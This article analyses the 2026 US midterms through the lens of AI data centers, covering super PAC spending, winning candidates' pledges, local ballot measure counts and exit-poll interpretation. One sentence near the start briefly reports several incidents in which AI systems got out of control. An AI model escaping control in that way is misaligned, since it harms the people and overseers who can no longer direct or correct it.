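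AI-skeptical groups were luckier in their choice of opponents. By late October they had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, according to Rouhandeh. In a good year for Republicans, the groups would probably have lost a series of races with the same spending, and Leading the Future might now be claiming credit.

There is little evidence that either network changed who won a seat. Leading the Future can cite Bores's defeat, although the man who beat him wants regulation. Evans's defeat counts in Public First's favor, but the network lost the race on which it spent by far the most. Public First has a stronger claim to have made the threat against supporters of regulation less frightening, by proving that they could get help on the same scale. It shares the credit for that with OpenAI's employees and the public. Hashim and Irwin gave most weight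 to the public's demand for regulation, which grew after several incidents in which AI systems got out of control.

Hashim and Irwin expected Leading the Future to regroup and return in 2028 with a more partisan plan. A network that sided openly with Republicans would struggle to get its national rulebook through a Democratic Congress. Others in the industry had already begun to prepare for one, and Legum and Crosby reported in September that the industry had turned to Carney to repair its relations with the Democrats.

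## What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, Democrats won control of Congress and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Dozens of towns, cities and counties also voted on data center measures, and nearly everywhere voters chose to restrict construction. Most of these measures dealt directly with data centers, which makes the local results easy to interpret. The candidates' results are harder to interpret because voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the war in Iran.

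The Democrats' gains in the states may matter more to the industry than their gains in Congress, because states grant permits, approve electricity rates and offer tax breaks. *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Democrats gained full control of state government in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reported that the party will hold a majority of state legislative chambers for the first time since 2010.

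### Winners who campaigned against data centers

Many of the winning Democrats had promised to restrict data centers, though they did not all want the same thing.

| Winner | Office | Position on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Gina Hinojosa | Governor of Texas | An immediate moratorium on new permits until the legislature acts |
| Keisha Lance Bottoms | Governor of Georgia | A statewide pause on construction |
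| Hannah Pingree | Governor of Maine | A statewide pause on construction |
| Clayton Tucker | Texas agriculture commissioner | Support for communities that fight data centers |
| James Talarico | U.S. senator from Texas | Repeal of the state's sales tax exemption |
| Sherrod Brown | U.S. senator from Ohio | A moratorium |
| Abdul El-Sayed | U.S. senator from Michigan | A pause on new AI data centers, and federal regulation |

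Texas had not had a Democratic governor since 1995, and Tucker is the first Democrat to win the agriculture post since 1986. He told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory, because ranchers everywhere feared for their dwindling water. Tucker may not be the best judge of why he won, but the issue clearly had appeal in rural Texas. Sid Miller, the Republican he will replace, had himself called for a ban.

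In Ohio, Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Amy Acton, a Democrat, won the Ohio governor's race.

A less prominent result in Georgia could affect electricity bills sooner than any of these. Democrats won a third seat on the state's five-member Public Service Commission, giving them control for the first time since 1996, Ruddock reported. The new majority may find it hard to undo the expansion for data centers that the commission approved for Georgia Power in 2025, but it will rule on the utility's future requests.

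Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026), in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, counted at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a federal moratorium, 17 of whom took a seat from the other party. They write for More Perfect Union, a media outlet that campaigns against corporate power, and did not compare the winners with candidates who made the same promise and lost. Even if the count misses some supporters, 47 members are only about 9% of Congress, so a national moratorium is still far from having majority support.

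### Ohio and the local ballot measures

In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 local measures on data centers in ten states on November 3. The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of them. Lundry had built an online tracker that followed the returns.

Ohio had 21 of these measures, far more than any other state. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages. All ten passed, and several, including those in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton, won more than 70% of the vote. A charter is a city's basic law. A council can usually repeal its own ordinance when a developer makes a good offer, but it needs another public vote to change the charter.

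Most of the size limits on the ballot were 25 megawatts, half the threshold in New York's moratorium. A limit that size allows a small data center that serves local businesses but keeps out the campuses AI companies want to build, which can need hundreds or thousands of megawatts.

Voters in some Ohio towns overruled their councils. Wilmington's council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers in February, and residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned every rezoning, by about 80%. In Ashville, voters rejected the village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant by a similar margin.

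| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and other pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on how officials approve large developments | 5 | 51% |
| A financial condition on tax breaks, in Perry, Ohio | 1 | 87% |

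The advisory votes, which included questions in five Illinois townships, have no legal force. In Perry, the developer of a very large data center must now post a bond before getting a tax break.

Lundry concluded that people oppose a data center most firmly when they can picture it. Measures that used the words "data center" averaged 76% for the side favoring restrictions, compared with 64% for the nine that did not. Grove City, Ohio, passed a requirement for public votes on big developments with only 55%. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents could get a say over a data center planned at an old power plant only by adopting zoning for the whole township. They adopted it with 53% of 627 votes, the narrowest result of the night. Some residents who disliked the data center may have voted against zoning because they disliked it more.

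Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections, sorted the bans a little differently. Bonatesta listed five full bans (three in Ohio, one in California and one in Florida) and twelve partial bans (eight in Ohio, three in Kansas and one in Maine). Eleven of the 17 were in Ohio.

Larger places voted much like small ones. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 ballots were for restriction. In Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, some ballots were still uncounted when Lundry published his results, but 83% of those counted were for locking in an existing ban.

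### Harwood, North Dakota

The one defeat came in Harwood, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, where voters rejected a proposal by 325 to 105. Several headlines described this as a vote in favor of data centers.

The proposal would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project, according to Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). It did not mention data centers, and it would not have affected the multibillion-dollar one that Applied Digital is building in the town, because the council rezoned that land in 2025. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the proposal, disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers. Residents who had pushed for the proposal also called the headlines misleading, saying that a campaign against it had played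 a major role in its defeat, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

### Why the published counts differ

News outlets gave different totals for the local measures in the two weeks after the election. Late on election night, Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) used Lundry's tracker to report that 33 restrictions had passed or were leading. The next day, *It was a data center election after all* (2026), in Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, reported that the restricting side had won all but two of 41 races. Fortune's *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that it had won all but one of 45. Ballotpedia's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) later counted 47 measures for the whole year.

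| Date of count | Source | Wins for restriction | Votes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 4 | Reason | 39 of 41 | November 3, early returns |
| November 6 | Bonatesta | 40 of 41 | November 3, Ballotpedia's list |
| November 7 | Rogelberg | 44 of 45 | November 3 |
| November 8 | Lundry | 46 of 47 | November 3, the tracker's list |
| November 10 | Slade and colleagues | 44 of 47 | November 3 |
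| November 13 | McCauley | 46 of 47 | All of 2026 |

Ballotpedia and Lundry disagree about six measures. Lundry included votes prompted by a data center even if the text did not mention one, and Ballotpedia may have left out some of these. The figure of 44 of 47 is probably out of date. Slade and colleagues wrote in the same article that all but one measure had passed, with eight still being counted, which fits Lundry's total better. Ballotpedia's 46 of 47 matches Lundry's number only by coincidence, because it includes votes from earlier in the year.

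It is also imprecise to say that these measures "passed." Voters approved 33 restrictions. Another 13 of the 47 measures would have allowed a data center, and the restricting side won those because voters rejected them.

The best available total for November 3 is 46 of 47. Lundry published it before local officials had certified every result, but ten days after the election Ballotpedia still listed only one win for the other side in all of 2026.

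### How many people voted on them

Slade and colleagues report 265,967 votes across all these measures, or about 5,700 per measure. More than 100 million Americans voted in each of the two previous midterms, so probably fewer than three in every thousand voters in 2026 voted on one of the local measures.

Slade and colleagues also wrote that 77% of all these voters chose restriction. Lundry puts that share at 73% and gives 77% as the median result, so Slade and colleagues seem to have confused the two. The median gives a township with 600 voters the same weight as a county with 10,000.

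The places that voted were not a random sample either, since towns that wanted a data center had no reason to vote on banning one. Measures generally reach the ballot because residents collect signatures or a council feels pressure to act, and both are more likely where a developer has already appeared.

Even so, the local margins were close to national opinion. NBC and CBS exit polls both found that 76% of voters opposed a data center in their own community, and the Associated Press found that about three-quarters did. The networks have usually shared one exit poll, so their matching figures may come from the same interviews. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data center.

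People were much less opposed to data centers outside their own area. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Local ballot measures therefore concern the data centers that voters oppose most, so a vote of 73% in Ohio townships does not mean that 73% of Americans want construction to stop.

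### Two exit polls

NBC found that 56% of voters called data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is the most quoted evidence that data centers affected the national result. The Associated Press, which ran its own survey, wrote that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters.

The two surveys produced similar results. In NBC's poll, 23% of voters chose "crucial" and 33% chose "major," according to Lundry. In the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about one in four called AI data centers "crucial." NBC's headline number is larger because it also includes voters who chose "major."

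Accounts of NBC's question also differ. Lundry says it covered both AI and data centers, while Reason says it covered AI data centers. If Lundry is right, the 56% may include people who were worried about jobs or chatbots but had no opinion on a local data center.

Voters could also call many issues a factor. In NBC's poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Data centers ranked well below all four. When the AP asked for the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten voters chose the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving at most about three in ten for all other issues. In another NBC poll, conducted in October, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue.

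An experiment before the election shows how much the wording of the question matters. The polling firm TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how strongly the candidates' views on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It asked the other half whether those views had affected their choice at all, with a follow-up question only for those who said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey and had reason to welcome the lower number, but because voters were assigned at random, the 24-point gap is hard to explain by anything except the wording. NBC's 56% is close to the result TrueDot got without the initial yes-or-no question.

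Data centers were therefore a real issue for between a quarter and a half of voters, but the main issue for very few. The small number who ranked them first may understate their importance. Christian Britschgi argued in Reason that people oppose data centers mainly because they fear higher electricity prices, so some opponents would have chosen the cost of living instead. TrueDot's respondents most often named higher electricity bills as their biggest worry about data centers (23%), ahead of harm from AI (15%). Lundry similarly thought the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of it "voters could see, point to, and vote against."

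### Whether data centers elected Democrats

Most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But Democrats were already more opposed to data centers, so this would have been true even if nobody had changed their vote over the issue. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, but they still overwhelmingly voted Republican.

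Other evidence comes from groups with a stake in the answer. Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, released a Hart Research exit poll that it said gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The poll shows which party people preferred on the issue, but they may have chosen their candidate for other reasons. In The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, Aronoff (2026) pointed to the party's surprise win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. Data centers may well have mattered there, but one district in a very good year for Democrats cannot settle the question.

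In several races, party seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on data centers. Greg Abbott in Texas and Mike Rogers in Michigan had called for pauses, and Roger Marshall of Kansas had supported local moratoriums, but all three Republicans lost, perhaps partly because voters doubted their sincerity. In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor had attacked his opponent over data centers, but Democrats still took full control of the state government.

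### Newsweek's scorecard

The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI "boosters." Before the election, Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), based on votes and public statements. It concluded that the members most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose.

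The 13 names cannot support that conclusion without a comparison with the Republicans who won. If three-quarters of all House Republicans were boosters and the party lost 15 seats at random, about 11 of the losers would be boosters on average, and 13 or more would be boosters about a quarter of the time. If only half were boosters, 13 or more of the losers would be boosters less than once in 200 tries, and the finding would be striking.

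Newsweek's averages suggest that boosters were common among congressional Republicans, who averaged 3.64 on data centers, a score Newsweek labels "Lean Booster." Democrats averaged 1.97. Because Republicans lost seats across the country, most of the defeated members were bound to share the party's usual view. A fairer test would compare them with Republicans who survived in equally competitive districts, to see whether boosters lost more ground.

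The label is also a poor guide to a member's record on data centers, which were only one of the scorecard's five subjects. The 13 included Gabe Evans of Colorado, who led the House bill on data centers' electricity costs, and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, who wanted to protect towns from developers' lawsuits. Voters angry about data centers had less reason to punish these two than to punish most of their colleagues.

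Newsweek miscalculated its Senate figure, describing two of five defeated Republicans as 60%. It apparently added Darline Graham, whom it mentions for the AI money behind her campaign rather than for her score. It also published its tally before officials had finished counting votes in some races.

### $380 million in television advertising

Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, the Associated Press reported, citing the tracking firm AdImpact. Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, so they spent at least $285 million. The total is nearly five times what the AI super PACs spent on federal races. Newsweek reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centers. AdImpact's total is broader because it counts any advertisement that mentions data centers, even one mostly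 about another issue, such as grocery prices.

The spending shows that campaign professionals in both parties thought the subject worth airtime, and polling supported them. In October, half of Americans opposed a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). Americans had also become more likely to oppose than to support a candidate who favored construction.

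The advertisements may not have worked, however. Britschgi cited an analysis, posted on X the day after the election, which found that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. He suggested that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for a Democrat to stand out. A simpler explanation is that campaigns spend most on television in close races, where candidates get a smaller share of the vote than in safe seats, regardless of what they advertise. A useful comparison would match candidates in similar districts, or compare each candidate's result with the party's previous result in the same place.

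### The first weeks after the vote

Most of the winners take office in January, so they have not yet had a chance to keep their promises. Politicians already in office acted first, and they took opposing positions. Josh Hawley joined the calls for a national moratorium, while Abbott's administration resumed issuing permits to data centers less than two weeks after he lost.

Shares in SpaceX and Tesla, Elon Musk's two Texas-based companies, fell 4% and 5% on the first morning after the election, according to Slade and colleagues. Both companies do much more than run data centers, so the fall is at most a rough sign of what investors expect from Hinojosa. Slade and colleagues also counted six winning candidates for governor who support moratoriums, four of whom took the office from a Republican. They cited an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that the new governors could affect 41% of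 the country's data centers awaiting construction.

In *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, Mathis (2026) reports that Politico expected a milder outcome. It thought the results were unlikely to stop the spread of data centers but could make them more expensive. New governors might try to satisfy voters without losing construction jobs, and companies could move to states with fewer restrictions. Mathis also cites a report in Time that the industry expects Democrats in Congress to summon executives to hearings and undo Republican attempts to block state AI laws.

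Four more local measures were scheduled for December, after the midterms, in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, were due to decide on December 1 whether to uphold two bond plans, of up to $50 billion and up to $5 billion, for a data center owned by the company Serverfarm. The council approved both in July, and residents gathered 425 signatures against each. The vote concerns only the financing, so the company could still try to build without the bonds. Voters in Hollis, Maine, will decide on a moratorium on December 8.
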